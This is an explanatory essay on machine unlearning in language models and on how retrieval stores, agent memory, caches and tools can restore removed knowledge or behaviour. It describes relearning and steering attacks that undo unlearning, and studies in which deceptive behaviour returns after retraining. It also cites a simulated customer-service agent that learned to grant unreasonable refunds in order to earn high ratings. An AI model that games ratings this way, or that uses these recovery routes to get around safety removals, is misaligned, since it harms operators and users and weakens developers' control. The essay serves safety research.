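# Whether retrieval stores and agent memory defeat attempts to remove unsafe model behavior

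## Removing a behavior from a model that has memory and retrieval

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model's weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge or behavior, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to compute its answers. Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous technical knowledge, unwanted behavior and private information. They choose a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep, and then question the changed model about both.

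Most people only use a model as part of an assistant or an agent (a model that calls software tools in a loop). These systems also read documents, look up notes from earlier sessions, run searches and sometimes reuse answers they gave to other people. This material is stored outside the weights, so changing the weights doesn't remove it. A product can therefore still show an unsafe behavior after unlearning has removed it from the model.

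### What a deployed system contains

A model keeps only its weights between requests. Anything else it uses must be in its context, which is all the text it receives when it answers. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and message history as context. Much of the rest of the system exists to fill the context.

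A retrieval store is a collection of documents, such as manuals or company policies, from which software fetches passages into the context. Agent memory holds records of past sessions. Some records are plain episodes, which *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes as pairs of a past task and what the agent did about it. Others are derived memories, such as a summary or user profile that the system wrote from earlier records. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the appeal of memory is that an agent can adapt to experience without costly updates to its weights. Because what the agent learns this way is stored outside its weights, updating the weights does not change it.

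Search and database tools let the agent pull in more text while it works. An answer cache keeps old replies for reuse. Logs record what happened, for debugging, safety reviews and sometimes later training.

Consumer products have many of these parts too. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for a reply. A saved memory is stored separately from the chat that produced it, so deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory. To remove a fact, a user has to delete both, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

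### How the system finds a relevant record

Stores can be very large and the context is limited, so something has to choose. The usual method relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, which a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "I want my money back" and "please refund my order" share hardly a word, yet their embeddings should lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows:

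cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Memory software typically retrieves the few records with the highest scores. Among the agents Xiong and colleagues studied, one that answers questions about health records retrieved four past episodes for each task, and a driving agent retrieved one. For very large stores, databases use approximate search, which moves from one vector to a nearby one instead of checking every entry.

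Caches can use the same arithmetic with a cutoff. The simplest cache returns a stored reply only when the new request is identical to an old one. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) describes a semantic cache, which returns a stored reply whenever the similarity reaches a set threshold and runs the model only if nothing does. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) points out that the stored reply may only resemble the one the new request called for.

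Matching by meaning also makes the store harder to clean. An operator who deletes every record containing a certain name or phrase will miss paraphrases, which the search will still return.

### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Customers who get a refund they never asked for tend to leave five-star ratings. The shop periodically trains its model on well-rated conversations, so the habit of granting unrequested refunds ends up in the weights. When the shop notices the losses, it retrains the model to stop. In tests with only the refund policy in context, the new model grants refunds only to customers who ask and qualify.

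However, the shop leaves three things in place: several thousand episode records in which an unrequested refund led to a high rating; a summary, written by the memory software from those records, saying that refunds please customers; and a cache of replies from before the retraining.

A customer now writes that a kettle arrived four days late, but doesn't ask for anything. The system first embeds the message and checks the cache, where the similarity threshold is 0.90. An old message about a late toaster scores 0.93, so the system sends the reply saved with it, which apologizes and promises a refund. The model never runs, so its retraining doesn't affect the answer.

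Suppose instead that the closest cached message scores 0.84. The request goes on to the memory software, which fetches the four most similar episodes and the summary. The retrieval store supplies the refund policy. The model looks up the order with a tool and confirms that the kettle was late. It then writes its reply from a context that contains one policy against unrequested refunds and four examples of granting them. The model may behave as it was retrained to, or it may follow the examples.

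Afterward the system logs the exchange, caches the reply and stores a new episode. If the model gave the refund, that episode becomes material for the next summary. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this error reproduction, in which a faulty summary shapes new episodes and the next summary draws on them. If the shop trains on well-rated logs again, the habit can get back into the weights too. Backflow is the term for this movement of removed content from the weights into memory, or from memory back into answers and new memories.

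*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its experiences. The researchers tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds, and its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. Nobody had changed the weights, so the experiment shows that memory alone can create a refund habit. It does not show how often memory revives a habit that developers have trained away, because nobody had removed any behavior from the model beforehand.

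### Three ways a store can undo a removal

A store can most directly undo a removal by supplying the missing content. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that if someone puts removed knowledge back into the context, the model can behave as if it had never lost it. They call this "ununlearning", though a plainer name is in-context restoration. Their argument applies even to exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set, because a capable model can use what it reads whether or not it has seen it before. An agent can also fetch the content itself. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe unlearned models that call a tool, read the result and repeat it in the final answer, which they call tool-mediated recovery. The toaster reply is an extreme case because the cache delivers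 the whole answer and no model has to read anything.

A store can also cue content that is still in the weights, because a model may hold a fact and yet fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but cannot recall, and finds that recall depends heavily on how someone phrases the question. Much unlearning seems to damage recall more than storage. In one test in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), experimenters asked unlearned models for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. When they added the opening words of the answer, the models produced the forgotten keyword at a rate of about 0.9. Related facts can also help. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that ordinary models, without any unlearning, reach facts they otherwise miss after first recalling something on the same topic. Neither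 experiment used a retrieval store, but a fetched passage could easily contain an opening phrase or a related fact.

One result may be an example of cueing. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied three unlearning methods to each of two 8-billion-parameter models, then attached a memory. Scores on the forget set rose in five of the six cases, in one of them from 16.8% to 30.1%, although the memory bank held no record of the forgotten subject. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers removed from the weights, which would have to happen through cueing because there was no record to copy. But the score counts words that an answer shares with the reference answer, so memories in the right style could raise it without restoring any facts.

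Finally, a store can provide examples that the model imitates even when it lacks no information. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles one in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the old output as well, including its mistakes. They call this experience-following. *Experience Rot* (2026) relates it to other work in which models copy their own earlier responses within a conversation. Written lessons have a similar effect. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) took retail tasks for which the memory had returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong, and ran them 60 times with the lesson and 60 times without it. Removing the lesson reduced the error it encouraged from 50% of runs to 30%. The lesson contributed to the error, but there were other causes too, so the shop should not expect to fix its agent by deleting one summary.

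If the shop swapped in a model that had never granted an unrequested refund, the cache would still send out the toaster reply. The four episodes would also still be there for the new model to imitate. The agents that Shao and colleagues tested needed no prior habit, since without memory none of the models behaved unsafely in the test cases. Only cueing would stop, because the weights would contain nothing to cue. Better unlearning can therefore stop cueing, but the other two routes need changes to the stores or to what the model does with them.

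### What counts as success

Developers try to remove at least three kinds of things, and a result that counts as success for one can be failure for another.

Hazardous knowledge is information that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon. Removal succeeds if a determined user cannot get this information out of the system by any available means, and the system still has related harmless knowledge, such as ordinary biology. The standard test set for this, WMDP, consists of exam-style questions. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) caution that WMDP measures question answering and not harmful action.

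Unsafe conduct is something the system does, such as the refund agent's habit or a lost refusal, where a model begins to comply with harmful requests it used to decline. Removing this conduct doesn't require removing information. The refund agent still has to know what a refund is and pay people who are owed one. Removal succeeds if the system acts properly in the situations that used to trigger the conduct. The test has to run with the real memory attached, because the examples are stored there.

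Personal data calls for a stricter standard, partly because some laws give people a right to erasure. Someone's address has to be deleted from the stores, from everything derived from them and from the weights, even if the system has stopped mentioning it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an old address that passes from a record into a profile summary and a cached response. If the operator deletes only the record, another path still exposes the address, a failure they call split forgetting. Similarly, OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" control reduces references to a remembered fact but does not delete its source. A system's report that it has deleted information is also weak evidence. In the benchmark *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), no memory system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of requests to forget, and even when a system reported the information gone, a suitable prompt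 usually extracted it.

Declining to answer (abstention) is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge or personal data, because someone who asks differently may still get the content. It does show success when the aim is to restore refusals that the model had lost. An empty reply can also mean that something broke. When Lin and colleagues gave one of their unlearned models a search tool, the model returned nothing on roughly a quarter to a half of the questions, which lowered its forget-set score without any forgetting.

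### The question, stated precisely

Does removal from the weights hold for the whole system, and under what conditions? Lin and colleagues offer a definition that makes this testable. Let A be the complete agent: model, memory, tools and the rules for using them. Let c be a way of running it, for example with or without memory, and let s be a permitted strategy for questioning it. S scores how much of the target comes back, anywhere in the agent's steps or its final answer. Recoverability is then the worst case:

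Rec(A) = the highest value, over all c and s, of the average of S across questions about the target

Removal succeeds if Rec(A) stays below a small threshold and the agent's usefulness on everything else drops by no more than a second threshold. Rec(A) is measured in the worst case because an agent that reveals a secret in only one of ten configurations still retains it.

Xu and colleagues also consider time, because memories grow and indexes get rebuilt. They count a behavior as removed only if it stays removed on every path through the system, under every kind of access the test covers, and at every later check, while unrelated behavior changes little. If nobody has tested a path, the claim for that path is unsupported, even if the other paths passed. Testing the model without memory or retrieval therefore supports a claim only about the model.

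The refund habit can come back through memory only if some trace of it remains in a store, the similarity search selects that trace, and the model acts on it. The cache skips the last step. Preventing any one of the required steps stops that particular return, so whether memory defeats the removal depends on what an operator left behind, how the search ranks it, and how readily the model follows what it reads.

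Results from the bare model are a poor guide to how well unlearning works once the model has memory and retrieval. Of the three unlearning methods that Lin and colleagues applied to Qwen3-8B, the one with the lowest forget-set score on the bare model (16.8%) had the highest once memory and search were attached (36.9%). The other two scored lower in the full agent than on the bare model. Researchers have also done little work on removal in agents with memory. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it, and 27 with any means of undoing what a bad record had caused.

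## What unlearning removes from the weights

Cueing depends on what unlearning has left in the weights before anyone attaches a store. This is hard to measure because a low test score can have several causes.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The usual standard for unlearning is a model that never saw the forget set, which a developer could get by retraining from scratch on everything else. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two retraining runs give slightly different weights. Xu and colleagues therefore call unlearning exact only if it produces any given set of weights with the same probability as retraining would. Matching the retrained model's answers on a list of test questions does not meet this definition.

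Retraining meets this definition, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Leaving the material out of the original training data helps only if developers know in advance what to exclude. Most methods for language models therefore use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as a retrained one would. Some approximate methods for smaller models come with mathematical guarantees, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that these methods need calculations that are intractable for large language models. The evidence on how well approximate unlearning works in language models is almost entirely experimental.

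The definition also assumes that someone can list the training documents to remove. That may be possible for one patient's medical record, but it is much harder for hazardous biology, which a model may have learned by combining information from thousands of papers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data and "unlearning" for removing a broader concept or behavior, such as the refund agent's habit.

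For single facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that needs no list of documents. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been 1949, and that the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally,

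I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

### How the methods work

A language model learns by lowering its loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it should have predicted. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set and raises the loss. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set:

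L_GD = −L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget and L_retain are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. Training minimizes the whole expression, which pushes the forget loss up because it is subtracted.

Unfortunately, the forget loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient ascent can keep pushing just as hard on an example the model has already forgotten, until the model writes gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the push fade:

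L_NPO = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

Here x is a prompt and y is the answer to forget. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model, with weights θ, gives y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The positive number β controls how soon the push fades. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the ratio π_θ/π_ref shrinks toward zero and so does the push. With β = 1, for example, an answer that has become one-tenth as likely gets about 18% of the original push. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Developers often add a retain loss to NPO.

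Representation-based methods target the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model reads. The best known is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). *DUSK* (2025) describes RMU as pushing the activations for forget-set text toward random directions while keeping those for retain-set text close to the original model's. The later layers then receive little usable information when the forbidden topic comes up.

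Some products sold as unlearning filter the model's input or output, or edit its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *K-Bench* (2026) warns that these products may hide an answer while leaving the knowledge intact.

### What the main tests measure

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the TOFU benchmark from 20 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model first trains on all 200, and an unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the facts appear nowhere else, the researchers know exactly where the model learned them and can train a comparison model without them. Other questions test what the model should keep, moving steadily further from the target, from the remaining fictitious authors to real authors to general world facts.

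TOFU also measures the probabilities the model assigns to answers, not just its wording. Its truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct one, after adjusting for length. A low ratio means that the model still assigns more probability to the correct answer, even if it no longer outputs it. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the model that was never trained on the authors.

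*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests eight unlearning methods on Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. It checks whether the model can still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. It also checks whether the model keeps related knowledge (for the books, a fan wiki) and whether the method still works for large or repeated removals. Most of the methods reduced recitation and question answering to some degree, but only one avoided serious leakage about what was in the training data. Suppressing a text too strongly can also reveal that the model was trained on it. For example, if a model assigns a patient's record a much lower probability than a record it has never seen, this suggests that the patient's record was once in the training data.

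RWKU, which Jin, Cao and colleagues published in 2024, uses questions about real public figures. This makes it more realistic than TOFU, but it also makes success harder to define. Maini and colleagues ask what it would mean for a model to forget a former president, who appears in so many documents.

WMDP's questions, which are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, cover cybersecurity as well as biology. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. According to *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), WMDP's developers made the forget sets by defining a threat model, choosing subfields, and selecting relevant texts from high-quality databases.

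Success on one of these tests is weak evidence about another. Ataee and Triantafillou class TOFU and the news half of MUSE as closer to untraining, and WMDP as unlearning proper. On TOFU, most of the methods they ran barely changed the model internally. Such small changes may be enough to remove facts the model learned in a short round of extra training.

### What a low forget-set score can mean

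An unlearned model that scores 25% on WMDP may have lost the knowledge, but it may also still have it and fail to use it on questions of this form (suppression), decline to answer, or be too damaged to answer anything.

| Cause of the low score | Retain-set score | Rephrased questions | After retraining on some of the removed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | High | Score stays low | The other removed facts stay lost |
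| Suppression | High | Score may rise | The other removed facts come back |
| Refusal | High, if the model declines only on the target | Score may rise | The other removed facts come back |
| General damage | Low | Score stays low | Little comes back, because the model barely works |

Retain-set scores are most useful for exposing general damage. Ataee and Triantafillou ran 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on WMDP by 55%, but it also cut accuracy on neighboring subjects, such as college biology, by 57%. RMU cut accuracy by 48% on WMDP and 28% on neighboring subjects, so it was at least partly selective, though it still did a lot of harm to legitimate knowledge of biology and computer security.

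However, a retain set can easily miss the damage. Zhu and colleagues used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge from a Mistral model, with a forget set that other researchers had compiled by a simpler method than WMDP's. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 60%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 50% to under 5%. A test on MMLU alone would have missed this loss. Testing on the same retain set used in training is also risky. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that extra training on the retain set can restore the right behavior on that set and still leave errors on nearby questions outside it.

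Retain-set scores are much less useful for distinguishing deletion from suppression or a narrow refusal, since all three leave other knowledge intact. Rephrasing the questions helps distinguish them. In *TULIP* (2026), NPO and a variant of it did far worse on TOFU's forgetting measure once the researchers reworded the questions, which suggests that the methods had mainly stopped the original wording from eliciting the knowledge. The paper also cites evidence that storing the weights at lower numerical precision can bring back supposedly removed knowledge. Rounding the weights does not teach a model anything, so in those cases the weights must still have contained the knowledge.

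### Relearning experiments

The most informative check is to train the unlearned model a little more and see what returns. The test should use facts left out of this training, because the model may simply relearn the ones it trains on. Deeb and Roger chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so that training on some would not teach the model the rest. They unlearned all of the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. If the held-out facts came back, they must have survived in the weights.

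Facts that the model had learned in its original training came back after retraining. The researchers tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and kept only settings that reduced retain-set accuracy by at most 5%. Accuracy on facts held out of the retraining was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. These facts still returned when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain-set accuracy to 25%.

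The result was different for randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers taught the model in a separate round of fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but recovery was under 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays got at most 31.2% right after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. This is a good reason to distrust durability results from TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also note that their attack might miss remaining knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

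In more recent experiments, how much the model recovered after retraining depended on the unlearning method. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) unlearned the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set from Qwen3-4B, using several methods. They then retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the questions and tested it on the rest, scoring how many of the reference answer's words it produced. The original model scored 92. RMU lowered the score to 15, but retraining raised it to 89. With gradient difference, retraining raised the score from 20 to 45, and with NPO it stayed at 19.

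NPO's apparent deletion does not carry over well to other tests. On questions about real people, the NPO model's score recovered only from 0% to 9%, but its score on the people it was supposed to remember had dropped from 81% to 55%. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that three passes of retraining raised an NPO model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 26% to 51%. The retraining used text from the forget set, so some of the gain may be new learning.

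Forgotten content can return without an attack. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* shows that fine-tuning on harmless data that contains none of the target facts can revive it, and traces much of the effect to similar sentence structure. When Li and colleagues trained models on 1,000 ordinary instructions, the gradient-difference version of Qwen3-4B went from 0% to 22% on multiple-choice questions about the removed facts, which concerned real people. Part of this rise may be a return to guessing, since even a model without the facts should get some answers right by chance. The original 0% is suspicious for the same reason. Either the model was avoiding correct answers, which requires some information about them, or it was failing to choose an answer.

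These results show what knowledge remains in the weights for a retrieval store to cue, but not how easily a store would cue it. Relearning changes the weights, while a retrieved passage changes only what the model reads, so a fact that returns after hundreds of training examples might never return in response to a document.

### More durable methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why removed knowledge returns so quickly. They recorded a model's activations on forget-set text and found the directions in which these vary most. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many different texts share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves the model along these shared directions, so training on any similar text tends to move it back. In their simplified analysis, the fraction of the change that relearning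 reverses along direction k is roughly

1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse.

Xiao and colleagues' method removes the high-variance directions from the calculation, so unlearning has to change the model along the others. They combined the method with two existing techniques and tested it on WMDP biology using Deeb and Roger's procedure, in which the test facts differ from the retraining facts. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0%. Plain RMU lowered this to 26.7%, but retraining brought it back to 49.8%, and RMU had also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%. The best combination lowered the biology score to 22.8%, and retraining raised it only to 26.4%, about the level of guessing,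 with MMLU at 64.5%. On cybersecurity, retraining raised the score from 25.9% to 31.6%. These results are much better than any Deeb and Roger saw in 2024. However, Xiao and colleagues did not test the method against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or lower numerical precision, and a larger training budget might recover more.

A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, models badly damaged by gradient ascent and similar methods regained at most about 1 percentage point on WMDP, while RMU's model regained 27. Judged only by resistance to relearning, the damaged models would rank higher. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about how far unlearning moves the weights. A large change can look like thorough removal when it has mostly altered weights that the model needs for other things.

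Li and colleagues therefore tested whether their models could still learn something new. Their defense rehearses relearning during unlearning and trains the model to keep the target suppressed afterward. To protect everything else, they compare the model with a second copy that has received the same update. The simpler approach of holding the model close to its behavior before the rehearsal penalizes useful learning too. Both approaches cut TOFU recovery from 45 to about 25 in the gradient-difference version of Qwen3-4B. When the researchers trained the models to classify news stories, accuracy reached 87% with the updated copy as the reference and 82% with the simpler approach, compared with 88% for the original model. The defense reduced recovery but did not eliminate it, and RMU's model was still at 53 after retraining.

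A model that never saw the data is another useful baseline, because it will also learn something from the attack. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained its models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how easily they completed an answer from its opening. A modified form of NPO stayed close to the baseline throughout, which is about the best result this test allows. RMU rebounded more sharply, at least in its standard form.

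Other work from 2026 is less encouraging. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that nearly eliminated leaks on one TOFU test, but a single pass of training on the forget set still undid part of its gains. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) brought several methods to the same WMDP accuracy, about 40%, and then tried to reverse the unlearning. Strong enough attacks reversed every method, including the paper's own, though that one was generally slower to reverse. One of the attacks was steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the removed ability can return without retraining. Text in the context also changes activations, but less precisely, so a retrieved passage would probably have a weaker effect.

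Almost all of this evidence concerns knowledge, but *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) looks at conduct. The researchers trained deceptive behavior out of reasoning models and then retrained the models on examples of it. In one version, ten examples had almost no effect, with deception in about 3% of held-out tests, but 25 examples raised the rate to 88%. A hardened version also resisted ten examples, but in one model deception was back to 67% after 50. If the refund habit behaves similarly, the shop could bring it back by training on even a small share of its old refund conversations.

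## How text in the context restores removed knowledge

Even if unlearning left no knowledge in the weights for retrieved text to trigger, a document in the context could still supply the missing knowledge directly. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone cannot control what a model can do, however good the methods become.

### The argument

A model's answer depends on its weights and its context. Capable models can use facts that appear only in the context, an ability known as in-context learning. For example, a model can often play a newly invented card game after reading the rules. Unlearning changes the weights, but it has no effect on what users, documents and tools later put in the context. If one of them puts the removed facts there, the model should be able to answer roughly as it did before:

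M(x) ≈ M̂(c + x)

M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned one, x is a question about the removed topic, and c is text that supplies what M̂ lacks.

Text in the context can supply the removed knowledge even after exact unlearning, because a model that never trained on the forget set can still use that text. The paper therefore defines "ununlearning" to cover knowledge the model never learned as well as knowledge it has lost.

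Shumailov and colleagues apply the argument only to cases where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, such as help with a weapon. They leave out unlearning for privacy, which has a different aim. If a developer removes someone's address from the weights and a user then types the address into a chat, the model's ability to repeat it doesn't mean the removal failed.

### Tigers and zebras

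The context doesn't have to contain everything the model lost. In the paper's example, a model knows six basic features and builds other concepts from them: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer forbids tigers and removes the concept from a model perfectly. If a user then writes that a certain forbidden animal is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again, because it still knows what those words mean. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would no longer understand zebras. Removing "cat" would do less damage to the model's other knowledge, but the user could define it again from ears, eyes and a tail.

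Chemistry has the same problem. A developer may want a model to help with school chemistry essays but not with explosives, and both draw on much of the same basic knowledge. It is also hard to predict what someone could work out from a set of harmless facts, so nobody can list in advance every fact that could help someone make explosives.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) measured how much existing methods already damage harmless knowledge related to what they remove. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe, expert-level biology questions on topics close to the hazardous ones in WMDP. After RMU was used to remove hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, the model's accuracy on the safe questions fell from 98% to 47%, although its MMLU score fell by only about one percentage point. No human expert checked the biology questions, but results were similar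 in cybersecurity, where an expert did check them. Removing all the basic knowledge that hazardous and harmless topics share would presumably do even more damage.

The tiger example is harder for a model than repeating a supplied answer, because the model has to combine the user's definition with its remaining knowledge. A model with less knowledge of the surrounding subject will therefore need more text. Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, so they don't show how well a real model would do at either task.

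### Models that never learned the topic

The cleanest test would use an exactly unlearned model. The nearest practical substitute is pretraining data filtering, in which developers remove unwanted documents before they train the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in which documents the filter had removed.

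The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the unwanted topics. The strict version discards any document containing at least two of them, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. A looser version runs a small classifier on these documents and keeps the ones it classifies as harmless. Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

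O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. In a harder version where the models could not compare the options, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%, and guessing would get 25%. Filtering hardly affected general knowledge, with MMLU falling from 44.9% to 43.2%.

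The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the removed topics. Their scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the removed knowledge. The researchers note that running 10,000 steps is not much harder for anyone who can already run 100. They expect getting good training data to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

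Filtering only approximates exact removal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that developers of leading models increasingly filter their pretraining data, but that labeling so much text accurately is difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents also wastes good text. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, which describes models trained on DNA and protein sequences, warns that harmful knowledge may survive filtering in their inner layers, where common techniques can recover it.

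A developer can also suppress a topic during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and alternated ordinary training with gradient ascent on the unwanted knowledge. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. This makes the knowledge much harder to train back in, but the model could still use a passage placed in its context.

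### The open-book test

To test this ability, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from WMDP's forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question and the options. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. EleutherAI, which led the project, suggests in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both the abstract and background knowledge. Some knowledge may have slipped through the filter, but that can't explain much of the improvement, because the same models did so badly without the abstract.

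This is good evidence for the central claim of *UnUnlearning*, at least where the context contains the answer. It is weaker evidence for cases like the tiger example. The researchers wanted questions that a nonexpert could easily answer from the abstract, which mostly test reading. But they also told Claude to write PhD-level questions that required background knowledge, so some were probably harder. Either way, a model that can pick the right option out of four might still be unable to turn a paper into a workable plan.

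The test also assumes perfect retrieval. Each model received the right abstract with no misleading or irrelevant text around it, whereas an agent with a search tool has to find the passage first. On the other hand, the models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions. Current models read much better, so they would probably use the same abstract more effectively.

### Training that also impairs reading

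One group of models performed poorly even with the abstract in their context. O'Brien and colleagues had trained these models with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. The training aims to leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text and, on text about the forbidden topic, to turn them at right angles to their original direction so that later layers can no longer use them. Some models also received latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the activations to provoke the unwanted answers and train the model not to give them.

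A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still read about them in a document. Circuit-breaking acts whenever the topic comes up, whether the information comes from the weights or from a document. Filtered models with circuit-breaking were therefore less likely to answer the biology questions correctly, even when the answer was in the context. Adding plain circuit-breaking to the strictly filtered model lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general ability, from 43.2% to 39.5%, although the version with latent adversarial training scored 42.1%.

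Some ordinary unlearning methods have a similar effect. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models unlearn 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors, then asked about those authors with and without a passage that gave the answer. Another model graded the replies from 0 to 1. The table shows three of the six methods tested. The UNDIAL method trains the model toward new answers instead of penalizing the old ones.

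| Model and method | No passage | Passage supplied | Passage supplied, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

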